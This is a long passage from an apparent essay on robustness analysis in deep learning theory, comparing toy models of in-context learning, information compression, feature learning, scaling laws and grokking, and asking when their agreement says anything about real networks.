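ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾,  with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that the vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ makes on the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other method has a lower average error on the training tasks. A generalizing strategy ignores the list and applies ridge regression to the prompt:

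ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

This is the best method for vectors from the whole normal distribution.

Suppose that w is a single number, the training list contains only 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. If the prompt contains one example with x = 1 and y = 1, the memorizing strategy estimates w as 0.999 and ridge regression estimates it as 0.8. If the prompt comes from a new task and its example has x = 1 and y = 0.5, ridge regression gives 0.4, but the memorizing strategy gives 0.96. More examples like this one push the memorizing strategy's estimate closer to 1.

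Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks performed like the memorizing strategy and did badly on new tasks. Those trained on more tasks performed more like ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task should favour memorizing, and it did up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above the threshold, it brought the transformers closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

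One rival explanation is that the networks store their training tasks imprecisely, and that this blurring helps them with new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested a blurred version of the memorizing strategy, with the amount of blur chosen to work best on new tasks, and the transformers still did better.

### Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) replaced regression with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table of probabilities for moving between them. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 512 states from a list of 4 to 2,048 chains.

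Researchers have identified four strategies in small transformers trained on Markov chains. A network can memorize the training chains and look for the ones that best match the prompt, or it can generalize by estimating probabilities from the prompt alone. In either case, it can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states. If the prompt repeats 0, 1, 2, a network that generalizes from single states gives each of the three a probability of about a third, while one that generalizes from pairs predicts that 1 follows 0. A network that memorizes follows the most similar training chain, which may lead to a different prediction.

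Park and colleagues gave their networks this repeating prompt at different stages of training. Accuracy rose to 100% when the networks generalized from pairs, then fell to a third when they began to memorize. Similarly, with 128 training chains, the error on ordinary new chains dropped after about 600 training steps and then rose again, while the error on the training chains did not rise.

Park and colleagues measured the mixture of strategies at each stage by finding the weighted average of the four that best matched the network's predictions. The match was nearly perfect, with slightly larger errors where one strategy was replacing another. As a check, they added four arbitrary strategies, which received weights near zero. They fitted the weights only to sequences from the training chains, yet the weights also predicted the rise and fall of performance on new chains.

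### Images and labels

Singh, Chan and colleagues had already reported this kind of fading on a different task in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Each prompt contained eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But each class kept its label throughout training, so the network could also memorize the labels and ignore the other eight images.

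To test copying, the researchers gave two classes new labels, 0 and 1, at random in each prompt. To test memorizing, they left the class of the last image out of the examples. The ability to copy appeared early and later disappeared, while the training loss kept falling.

Singh and colleagues trained most of their networks for 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000, before copying peaked, so its networks appeared to keep the ability. When researchers find agreement by experiment, a result that seems to hold in every network may only reflect how long they trained the networks.

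Fading also appeared with more layers and with more images per class. It was slower with more classes, and when some classes were more common than others, as words are in natural text. When a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, the most common of 1,600 classes made up about 13% of the data, and copying appeared much later and faded slowly. When frequency was inversely proportional to the square of the rank, the most common class made up 61%, and the networks never learned to copy.

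### Changing the network

All three groups also varied the network or the way they trained it.

| Change | Effect on generalizing from the prompt |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | Regression: small networks need more tasks, larger ones do not (Raventós and colleagues). Markov chains: a network four times as wide needs 16 times as many chains (Park and colleagues) |
| More layers | Regression: small networks need more tasks (Raventós and colleagues). Images: no consistent effect on fading (Singh and colleagues) |
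| Wider feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer between attention steps | Markov chains: more chains needed (Park and colleagues) |
| Learned codes for the position of each token | Markov chains: four times as many chains needed (Park and colleagues) |
| One or 16 attention heads | Markov chains: little change (Park and colleagues) |
| Stronger penalty on large weights | Regression: fewer tasks needed, but larger errors (Raventós and colleagues). Images: fading slows and may stop (Singh and colleagues) |

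Across these changes, networks still generalized when the list of tasks was long enough, but the length needed varied widely, so the point at which networks switch from memorizing to generalizing is not robust. Larger networks tended to memorize more, probably because they have more room to store the list.

Park and colleagues also varied the task. When they reduced the number of states from ten to two, the networks almost never generalized from pairs, even with 2,048 chains, presumably because a table for two states is easy to memorize. The number of states matters as much as any change to the network listed in the table, and varying only the network would not have revealed this effect.

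Most of these changes stay within the transformer family. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Tong and Pehlevan that networks without attention can also learn regression and classification from examples in the prompt, sometimes about as well as transformers. Learning those tasks this way therefore does not require attention. Park and colleagues suspect that networks without attention would struggle with sequences where order matters.

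### One formula for three tasks

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, looked for a single account of these results. They trained small transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on a simpler relative of the Markov chains in which the network sees balls from one of D urns and predicts the colour of the next. They treated the network's prediction as an average of the two strategies,

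prediction = p × (memorizing) + (1 − p) × (generalizing)

and derived p as if training were a Bayesian choice between two hypotheses:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the loss on the training tasks is for the memorizing strategy. ΔK is a complexity penalty that grows with D because the memorizing strategy has to store every task. The researchers estimated a strategy's complexity by compressing its code and stored data and raising the compressed size to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks.

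Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. If memorizing has a lower loss, the evidence for it builds up until the network switches. With γΔL = 0.1, α = 0.5 and ΔK = 10, p is 0.7% after 2,500 steps, 50% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 22,500. If a longer list of tasks doubles the penalty and leaves the rest unchanged, the switch comes at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000.

The researchers fitted the three numbers to groups of 11 training runs with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, using 80% of the combinations of N and D and keeping the rest for testing. Across 72 groups, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression and matched 92% of their predictions for classification. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. The method of Park and colleagues, by contrast, needs new weights for every combination of N and D, so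 it can describe a switch but cannot predict when the next one will happen.

The formula also predicts that the time before a network switches to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks. This happened in networks trained on the urns, though the two longest runs deviated from the predicted times. Raventós and colleagues measured a similar time in regression, the step at which a network comes closest to ridge regression before moving away. It grew only as the 0.47th power of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. These results do not contradict each other, because the two groups measured different moments on different tasks, but they agree only that training on more tasks delays memorizing.

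Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both strategies, but approached the memorizing one faster. They infer that every network would switch if it trained long enough. However, they saw no switch in these runs, which lasted 100,000 steps, and Raventós and colleagues saw none above the threshold in 2 million. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues also allows the switching time to be infinite when the list of tasks is so long that both strategies make nearly the same predictions.

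### Where the formula fails

The formula does not describe the beginning of training, since a network with random weights cannot yet generalize. In regression, networks early in training can behave as if they always predict the average, a phase that Rubruck and colleagues studied in other networks. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore applied the formula only once a mixture of the two strategies matched the network well enough, using a cutoff they chose by judgment.

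In three groups of classification runs, networks with few items to learn memorized them far more readily than the formula predicted. The compressed code for the two strategies was about the same length, so the formula gave memorizing little advantage. The researchers multiplied the code length of the generalizing strategy by five in these groups, after which the formula fit well. They report this adjustment, but the fit in these groups is weaker evidence because they changed the model to obtain it.

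Some networks also switched only partly to memorizing, although the formula predicts a complete switch. Lowering the learning rate during training helped in some runs, but the effect sometimes disappeared when the researchers trained for longer or changed how they started training.

The same formula fits networks of different widths, but only if its fitted values change. Wider feedforward layers need a smaller β, which means a weaker penalty on complexity. Nobody can yet calculate these values for a new network without first training some copies of it.

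### A shared list of tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the regression, chain, urn and classification tasks in the same way, though the tasks look very different. In each case, the researcher draws a finite list of tasks from a simple distribution and generates fresh training sequences from the list. A model can then do well with a strategy based on the list or one based on the distribution behind it. This shared structure is a strong candidate for the common core.

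The core explains much of the agreement. Without a finite list of vectors w, there is nothing to memorize. Raventós and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which every sequence had a new w, and those transformers learned ridge regression. With a very short list, memorizing is easy and gives a lower loss. In between, the strategy the network learns depends on how long the list is and how long the network trains.

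So the agreement between tasks is weaker evidence than their variety suggests. The list of tasks makes the separate settings partly one model, like the general predator-prey model that Räz found behind several special cases. Researchers also chose these tasks because they were already known to show the effects or, in the case of the Markov chains, designed the task to reproduce them.

The variety still rules out the decline of induction heads as the general cause of fading. Induction heads are attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, and earlier work on classification had attributed fading to their decline. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that the transformers trained on urns never form induction heads, and their ability to generalize fades anyway. The decline of these heads may nonetheless be how fading happens in some networks.

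Theorists have also changed the type of model. Wurgaft and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2024), who solved the regression task for a simplified transformer with linear attention and found that its strategy also changes with the number of tasks. This is representational robustness, because it connects the experiments to a solvable model. But this model also learns from a finite list of tasks, so it does not test the core.

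A better test would use training data without a clear list of tasks, where tasks overlap, differ in length or blend into one another, as in natural text. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to sort a large body of text into tasks or count them.

### Matching predictions and matching methods

Many theorists have proposed that transformers learn in context by running gradient descent inside the network, with each layer adjusting an estimate of w the way a training step adjusts weights. For linear regression, theorists have written down transformer weights that do this. These constructions show that a transformer can run gradient descent, but not that training produces one that does. Raventós and colleagues note that more experiments are needed to test whether trained transformers do this.

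Different methods can give similar predictions, so agreement between predictions does not show which method a network uses. For example, gradient descent that stops early can give predictions much like those of ridge regression. A network that matches ridge regression might therefore use gradient descent, solve the equation in another way, or do neither.

The memorizing phase is harder to reconcile with the proposal. In the example with training tasks 1 and −1, the new prompt had x = 1 and y = 0.5. Gradient descent with small steps from zero keeps its estimate between 0 and 0.5, while the memorizing strategy estimates 0.96. Networks trained on few tasks behave like the memorizing strategy, so plain gradient descent on the prompt can describe, at most, networks trained on many tasks. The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent therefore needs a condition on the training data, even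 in the simplest artificial setting.

### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li used synthetic biographies to test how networks store facts rather than how they use a prompt. They chose each person's birth date from 67,200 possibilities and most other details from sets of 100 to 1,000, so a network was unlikely to guess them. They also reworded and shuffled the biographies, and sometimes replaced pronouns with the person's full name.

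In the earlier result, a network could answer questions about people left out of its practice questions only if it had read varied biographies of them. This depends on the order of training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and biographies from the start, accuracy exceeded 85% even with one biography per person, compared with 9.7% when they added the questions afterwards. They compare mixed training to studying to pass a test, because the network learns the facts from the questions first, and they consider it less practical. The claim that networks need varied text to learn facts should therefore be limited to networks that read the text first and practise on questions later.

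Allen-Zhu and Li also made the wording more realistic. For a later study of how many facts a network can store, they had the language model LLaMA2 write each biography 40 times. If a result holds for both the template sentences and these versions, the templates did not cause it. But the people and most of their details are still chosen independently at random. In natural text, someone's birthplace is a clue to their university, and a network can use such clues to guess facts it has not stored. Rewriting the sentences cannot show whether such clues affect the results.

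Other researchers have adopted the same data. *How do language models learn facts?* uses it partly because the facts are independent, which separates recall from reasoning. This is a good reason, but because both groups assume independence, their agreement does not test that assumption. The paper's claim that small models store these facts as large models do is also based on comparing separate studies of small and large models.

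### Evidence from natural text

Few of these experiments involve models trained on natural text. Singh and colleagues replaced their images with token embeddings from LLaMA language models. Copying also faded with these inputs, sooner than with images and from a lower peak. The embeddings came from models trained on natural text, but the labels and prompts were still artificial, and the network trained on them was small.

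Park and colleagues gave sequences of digits from new Markov chains to trained Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Without being told how the sequences were generated, the models did better than a method that counts single digits and worse than one that counts pairs. Larger models did better, and the 70-billion-parameter model improved when the prompt explained that each digit depended on the one before.

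This supports the claim that models trained on natural text can work out probabilities from a prompt, but it does not test the competition between strategies, because the chains were new and the models had no stored copies to use. Wider toy transformers needed more chains before they generalized from pairs, so the toy models alone would not suggest the effect of size seen here. The larger Llama models may have trained on text too varied to memorize, but nobody has measured its variety in the relevant sense.

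Fading would be the most informative effect to look for, because it appears consistently across the artificial settings and contradicts the expectation that a network keeps a useful ability once it has learned it. A test would need checkpoints from different stages of one language model's training, and prompts on which memorizing and generalizing give different answers. The Pythia models, which Belrose and colleagues tested at many stages of training, would be a good starting point.

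## What disagreement between toy models shows

Theorists often learn more from a failed robustness test than from a passed one, as Park and colleagues did when they changed the number of states in their Markov chains. Suppose a theorist is 90% sure that a false assumption makes no difference to a result, and replaces it with another assumption. The theorist's confidence rises to nearly 100% if the result still holds, but falls to zero if it disappears, in which case the theorist has found something the result depends on.

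If the two models differ in ten assumptions and only one causes the disagreement, the theorist can find it in at most four further tests by changing half of the remaining candidates each time. If several assumptions together cause the disagreement, the search takes longer and may not give a clear answer.

### Whether networks compress their inputs

The information bottleneck theory, which Naftali Tishby and others developed, holds that a good internal representation keeps whatever helps to predict the label and discards the rest. For an input X, a label Y and the outputs T of a hidden layer, the ideal layer minimizes

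I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets how much prediction is worth relative to compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that ordinary training moves networks towards this ideal. Their inputs were all 4,096 patterns of 12 binary values, and a rule gave each pattern one of two labels. The networks' layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins.

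Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases of training across 50 networks. In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. After about 350 epochs, the gradient's variation between batches exceeded its average size, so in their account the weights wandered at random and the layers lost irrelevant detail. They believed this compression largely explains why deep networks do not overfit.

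In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested the claim by reproducing the two phases with the original code and then replacing tanh with the ReLU. With this change, the measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using another method of estimating information.

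To find out why, they studied a single hidden unit with the output h = f(wx), where x is normally distributed, and calculated the information between x and the binned output. For tanh with 30 bins, the information is about 2.6 bits at w = 0.1, where the outputs occupy only a few bins near zero. At w = 1 the outputs spread over all the bins, and the information reaches 4.9 bits. At w = 100 nearly every output falls in the lowest or the highest bin, and the information drops to 1.15 bits. As w grows further, it approaches one bit, which gives only the sign of x. A ReLU unit puts all negative inputs in one bin but spreads the positive ones over more and more bins as w grows. Once its outputs cover many bins of fixed width, doubling w adds half a bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the information rises and then falls in tanh units but only rises in ReLU units.

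The fall also depends on the bins, which are part of the measurement and not of the network. A tanh function never maps two different numbers to the same output, so without binning, a layer of tanh units generally keeps, throughout training, all 12 bits that identify the input pattern.

Saxe and colleagues then studied deep linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly by assuming a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer. The network had 100 inputs and 100 hidden units and learned from a noisy linear teacher. It showed no compression, whether it generalized well or overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns both compressed and overfitted. Compression and good generalization can therefore each occur without the other.

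Two further tests showed that effects seen together in the original experiment can occur separately. Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from the gradient, and the networks compressed as before. They also trained a linear network with 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones. Its total information about the input rose, while its information about the useless inputs first rose and then fell. This fall happened while the network was fitting the useful inputs, so there was no separate phase of compression.

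### What the replies changed

One reply was that the ReLU result came from poorly chosen bins. Saxe and colleagues had divided the range from zero to the largest output of any unit at any time into 100 equal bins. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019) pointed out that the largest output can vary a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so all the outputs of some layers fall into the lowest bin. They instead chose bins for each layer and epoch so that each held equally many distinct values. Some ReLU networks then compressed and others did not, depending only on their random starting weights, and the rises and falls mostly cancelled out over 50 networks. Networks using ELU, Swish or a centred softplus, which also do not level off on both sides, compressed on average.

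Chelombiev and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights made ReLU networks compress, so compression doesn't require an activation function like tanh and depends on the training rule as well. Their results don't restore the original information bottleneck theory, though, because only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the need for bins by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement. The mutual information is then finite and describes the network that actually runs. Their tanh network still compressed, because training pushed the hidden representations of same-class inputs so close together that the noise blurred them into one another. When they added a constraint that kept the weight matrices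 close to orthonormal, the units no longer saturated and the compression vanished, while test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%.

Goldfeld and colleagues also trained a linear version of the 12-input network and found that it compressed, whereas Saxe and colleagues had seen no compression in linear networks. The results probably differ because the earlier network had as many hidden units as inputs, while this one passed 12 inputs through layers of 5, 4 and 3 units. Goldfeld and colleagues attribute the compression partly to this projection onto fewer units. The claim that linear networks do not compress must therefore be qualified by their width and, given the test with 70 useless inputs, by which information one counts.

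Another way around the problem is to build networks whose outputs are already discrete. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1, and showed that the estimate still fails for wide layers. Twenty binary units have about a million possible patterns, so almost every one of 10,000 test images may get its own pattern. The estimated information then stays at the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the network has learned. With 10,000 images, the method is reliable for up to about ten units, a limit that several earlier studies exceeded.

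Within that limit, most of their networks lost at least a quarter of their peak information about the input by the end of training. But across networks with different weight penalties, the rank correlation between final information and accuracy ranged from −0.76, where networks that kept less information were more accurate, to 0.86, where they were less accurate. A layer can lose information because it has dropped irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn the task, and the total alone can't show which happened.

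Whether compression occurs also depends on the task. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* reports that in 2019 Gabrié and colleagues found compression with ReLU units when the task mixed relevant and irrelevant information. Their result agrees with the experiment with 70 useless inputs, except that in theirs the total information about the input also fell.

Two more recent papers support the original picture using different measures. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the measure of information and reports compression for five activation functions, including cases where the standard measure shows none. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports both phases in the pretraining of OLMo2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Smaller models struggled to compress late in training. The paper's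 method scales each internal vector to length one and distributes it among random reference points according to its direction. Most of the results measure information about single tokens rather than the whole preceding text.

These findings may be correct, but they agree only roughly with the 2017 result, because one quantity can fall without the other falling. The claim that networks compress now has at least four versions, about binned outputs, noisy outputs, binary outputs and the directions of vectors. A theorist who wants to know whether compression helps networks generalize has to choose one version before training and vary that kind of compression separately from accuracy, as Goldfeld and colleagues did with their constraint on the weights.

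### How much data a hidden direction costs

In the compression dispute, the models disagreed about whether an effect exists. Kernel models and networks that learn features disagree about a number, which is how many examples they need. The standard test is a target that depends on one hidden direction,

y = g(u·x)

where x has d independent normal components and u is an unknown vector of length 1. The learner has to find u as well as the shape of g.

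A kernel model can't adapt its features to u. If its kernel treats all directions alike, it doesn't favor polynomials in u·x over other polynomials of the same degree. In work beginning in 2019, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved that such a model needs about dᵖ examples to learn the part of a target with degree p. With d = 100, for example, there are about 4.4 million independent terms of degree four, but the model's prediction is a weighted sum of only n functions, one for each training example. For a typical u, it can therefore capture only a fraction n/4,400,000 of a quartic target, which is about 0.2% with 10,000 examples.

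Gradient descent on the first layer can find u before it learns g. Take one hidden unit with random weights w of length 1, in a network whose output is still near zero. By a standard identity for normal variables, the average gradient has a component along u of roughly

c₁ + c₂(w·u) + c₃(w·u)² + …

where each cₖ is proportional to the size of the degree-k part of g. In d dimensions, w·u is typically about 1/√d. The gradient from n examples also contains random error of length about √(d/n). The direction u stands out once the first nonzero term exceeds that error:

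| Lowest-degree part of g | Size of the signal | Examples needed for one gradient step | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 1 | d | 100 |
| Quadratic | about 1/√d | d² | 10,000 |
| Cubic | about 1/d | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The figures leave out constants, but they show on which tasks the two families differ. If g is purely linear, both need about d examples. If g is purely quadratic, a single gradient step needs about d² examples, as many as the kernel needs. The gap is large when g has both low-degree and high-degree parts, such as a quadratic plus a quartic. The network finds u from the quadratic part and can then fit the quartic along a single line, while the kernel still has to fit 4.4 million terms.

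Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved in 2022 that a two-layer network can learn polynomials of degree p that depend on r hidden directions in d dimensions from about d²r + drᵖ examples, while kernels need about dᵖ. With d = 100, r = 1 and p = 4, this is about 10,000 against 100 million. Their proof requires the target to have a quadratic part along each hidden direction. For a purely cubic target, one gradient step gains nothing over a kernel, though many small steps help. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath showed in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step needs about d² examples for such a target.

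In 2022, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues identified the size of the gradient step as another condition. They let the number of examples grow in proportion to the input dimension d, took one gradient step on the first layer and then fitted the last layer by ridge regression. With a small step, the new features gave lower error than random ones but did not beat the best linear function of the inputs, because replacing the features with normal variables still left the error unchanged. With a large enough step, the network beat a wide range of kernels on some targets.

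All of these results assume that inputs vary equally in every direction. In 2020, Ghorbani and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that the kernel's disadvantage shrinks when inputs vary much more along the directions that determine the label, because the kernel's largest eigenvalues then belong to useful patterns. Photographs may well be like this, since neighbouring pixels vary together and broad patterns carry much of what identifies an object. So we can't assume that the gap in the proofs holds for images, and the 34-point difference that Chizat and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 doesn't confirm that it does.

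### How fast the loss falls

The families also give different rates of improvement. In many large networks, the loss falls roughly as a power of training time, model size or the amount of data, a pattern called a scaling law. Kernel theory predicts such laws, but according to several studies cited in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), its exponents do not match those of networks that learn features.

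In that paper, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan solve a model that can train in either way. It has two trainable layers on top of a long fixed list of features. In lazy training, its loss falls with time t as t^(−β), where a smaller β means a harder task. When features change, the exponent becomes

2β/(1 + β) for β < 1,  and β for β ≥ 1

With β = 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so cutting the loss tenfold takes about 32 times as much training instead of 100 times. For the hardest tasks, where β is close to zero, the exponent nearly doubles. With β = 2, both kinds of training need about 3.2 times as long to cut the loss tenfold.

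The two-weight network f(x) = abx helps explain why the change happens at β = 1. Its kernel grows as it learns, so learning speeds up. In the larger model, the squared weights of an easy target have a finite sum, so the kernel only grows to a fixed size. Training is faster by a constant factor, which does not change the exponent. For a hard target, the sum is infinite, so the kernel keeps growing as the network learns finer detail, and the speed-up keeps increasing.

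Comparing the two regimes therefore shows that feature learning improves the scaling exponent only on tasks that meet a certain condition. A theorist who tested only easy tasks would have found the same exponent in both regimes and might have concluded that changing features are irrelevant to scaling. The condition is hard to check because β depends on both the starting kernel and the target, and for natural data theorists can only estimate it from measurements.

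### When an analysis and a simulation disagree

Choices that theorists barely think of as assumptions can also have large effects. In teacher-student models, they usually draw the teacher's weights from a normal distribution. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared this standard choice with two others. In one, the teacher's units pointed in directions as different as possible, and half of them had negative output weights. In the other, all the units pointed into a narrow cone and had positive output weights. They trained many students on each teacher and counted those that copied it, reaching a loss below 10⁻¹⁸. Students copied the varied teachers most often and the narrow ones least often in almost every setting, whether the units were ReLU, softplus or tanh.

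Their own solvable model seemed to imply the opposite. For a teacher and student with two ReLU units each, they reduced the loss to a function of two angles. When the teacher's output weights had the same sign, every student reached the solution. When the signs differed, some students got stuck with both units on the same teacher unit.

The reduction assumes unlimited normally distributed data, no biases and output weights that are always at their best values. In a finite dataset, a ReLU unit can drift so far that all the data lie on one side of its bend. It then acts as a linear unit or outputs nothing, and it may never recover. This trap does not exist with unlimited normal data, because some data lie on both sides of every bend. Narrow teachers create many such traps, which the solvable model leaves out. This mismatch led Sandbrink and colleagues to a change that the solvable model alone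 would not have suggested. They made the students' output weights learn faster and their biases learn more slowly, which brings training closer to the model's assumptions, and more students succeeded on all three kinds of teacher.

### Delayed generalization

Toy models sometimes produce the same curve but imply different causes for it. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. When trained on half of all division problems, the networks got nearly every training problem right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other problems stayed low for about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this grokking, and many researchers took it as a change from memorizing answers to understanding the rule.

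The same delay appears in models that make no shift from memorizing to understanding. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) derived it for a linear student that learns from a linear teacher with normally distributed inputs. They found that the sharp rise in accuracy can be an artifact of how accuracy is measured.

For example, suppose the inputs have variance 1 in two directions, but the training sample happens to have variance 1 in one and 0.01 in the other. The error in the student's weight for the weak direction then shrinks as e^(−0.01t), starting from 1. Training examples hardly vary in that direction, so the prediction error on them is ten times smaller than on new inputs. If an answer counts as correct when it is within 0.1 of the true value, the student gets 99% of the training examples right at time 100 but only about 21% of new ones. At time 330, it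 gets 99% of the new ones right. Throughout the delay, the loss on new inputs falls by the same fraction per unit of time, and no new process begins. Weak directions are common when the training examples barely outnumber the input dimensions, which is also when the double descent peak occurs.

Linear models can also generalize late because of directions that the training data do not contain. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that ridge regression with more weights than examples can fit its training data early, do badly on new data for a long time and generalize in the end. The proof covers any target that is linear in a fixed set of features. In directions missing from the data, only the penalty changes the weights, so the starting weights shrink as e^(−λt). With λ = 0.001, a starting weight of 10 takes about 4,600 units of time to fall to 0.1. In a direction where the data have variance 1,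 an error of the same size takes about 4.6. Inputs that carry no signal should lengthen such a delay, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports that adding spurious inputs widened the gap between fitting and generalizing. The same paper finds grokking in Gaussian processes, a kernel-based statistical method, when gradient descent tunes their settings.

In other models, the features have to change. Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on a polynomial without a weight penalty. The network first fitted the training data with its starting features, as a kernel model would, and generalized only when those features began to change. Multiplying the output by a larger constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay before generalization. They found grokking when the starting features suited the task badly and the dataset was large enough for the network to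 learn the rule eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fell together.

Mallinar and colleagues (2024) fitted a kernel model to modular arithmetic exactly, without a neural network or gradient descent. They used the model's gradients to find which combinations of inputs affected its output most, changed the kernel accordingly and fitted the model again. Over a few rounds, accuracy on new problems rose from near zero to 100%. The training loss was zero in every round and the test loss did not change in the early rounds, so neither indicated that accuracy would rise. The final features had the same repeating structure as those of neural networks that solve the task.

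| Model | What happens during the delay | What should shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear student with weak directions in the data | The error shrinks steadily towards the accuracy threshold | More examples, or a looser threshold |
| Ridge regression with more weights than examples | Leftover starting weights decay | A stronger penalty, or smaller starting weights |
| Two-layer network that starts lazy | The features begin to change | A smaller output scale |
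| Kernel model that revises its kernel | The kernel adapts to the task | Starting features that suit the task |

Together, these models support one weak claim, that success on new inputs comes late when training fits the examples quickly but only slowly changes something that matters for new inputs. Their shared curve also shows that the delay does not require depth, nonlinear functions, gradient descent or a switch to a new method. So a delay on its own is poor evidence that a network has stopped memorizing and begun to understand. The curve does not show what the slow process is in any particular network. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) lists many proposals, including a phase transition like those in physics, oscillations in training, the penalty on weights and limited numerical precision, and adds a linear classifier that groks without the last three.

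For modular arithmetic, some of the candidates can be ruled out. A linear model that receives each number as a separate input can't represent addition on a clock, and the kernel model of Mallinar and colleagues got almost nothing right before its kernel changed. Weak directions in fixed features are therefore not enough, and the features have to change. It is still unclear what sets the timing. *To Grok Grokking* reports experiments in which the delay in nonlinear networks depends on the training settings in qualitatively the same way as in ridge regression, which is consistent with leftover weights decaying slowly. But Lyu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small penalty can also move a network with large starting weights from lazy to rich training, so a delay that shrinks under a stronger penalty fits both accounts.

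To test whether late generalization requires changing features or only decaying weights, an experiment has to hold the features fixed. A researcher could linearize a nonlinear network at its starting weights and train both versions with the same penalty on the same data. If the linearized version also generalizes late, decaying weights are enough for that task. If only the full network generalizes, the features have to change, and the researcher can measure whether the tangent kernel starts to change before the test loss falls. The answer may differ between tasks, since the linear students and the clock-arithmetic models grok for different reasons.

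## From toy models to real networks

A robust theorem can be true even if no real network has its common core. To apply one to a particular network, such as an image classifier, a theorist needs the two premises that Weisberg named and a third about size:

- Presence: the common core exists in the classifier.
- No interference: nothing else in the classifier cancels the core's effect.
- Size: the theorist knows how large the effect is, at least well enough to tell whether it matters.

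Agreement among toy models can't establish any of these three claims, because they are all about the classifier. The claims can fail separately, as double descent shows. Large language models probably lack the core, because they have too few weights to fit their training text exactly. In an image network, a tuned penalty on large weights can cancel the peak, and if the labels contain little noise, the peak may be too small to see.

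### Whether models split into true and false parts

To check whether the core of a toy model is present in a real network, a theorist has to separate that core from the model's auxiliary assumptions. The philosopher Rice (2019) argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that this is often impossible. In his view, Weisberg's procedure assumes that a real system divides into relevant and irrelevant features, that a model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the accurate parts match the relevant features. Rice disputes only the last two assumptions.

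Rice's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Its derivation assumes that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on each other and have statistically independent velocities. Physicists need these false assumptions to apply the central limit theorem, which gives the velocities their bell-shaped distribution. If they removed the assumptions, what is left would not be accurate. Rice also cites the Hardy–Weinberg theorem, whose false assumption distorts something that makes a difference, because it leaves out chance, which affects the evolution of every real population.

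Rice counts an idealization as separable if scientists could remove or replace it without disturbing what the accurate parts of the model contribute. Some assumptions in learning theory fail this test, such as infinite width, which keeps the tangent kernel constant but also freezes the features. Others pass it, as when theorists replaced the normally distributed features in linear regression with random nonlinear ones and the double descent peak stayed where it was. Theorists can therefore use robustness analysis to check whether an assumption is separable, but only if they know how to replace it.

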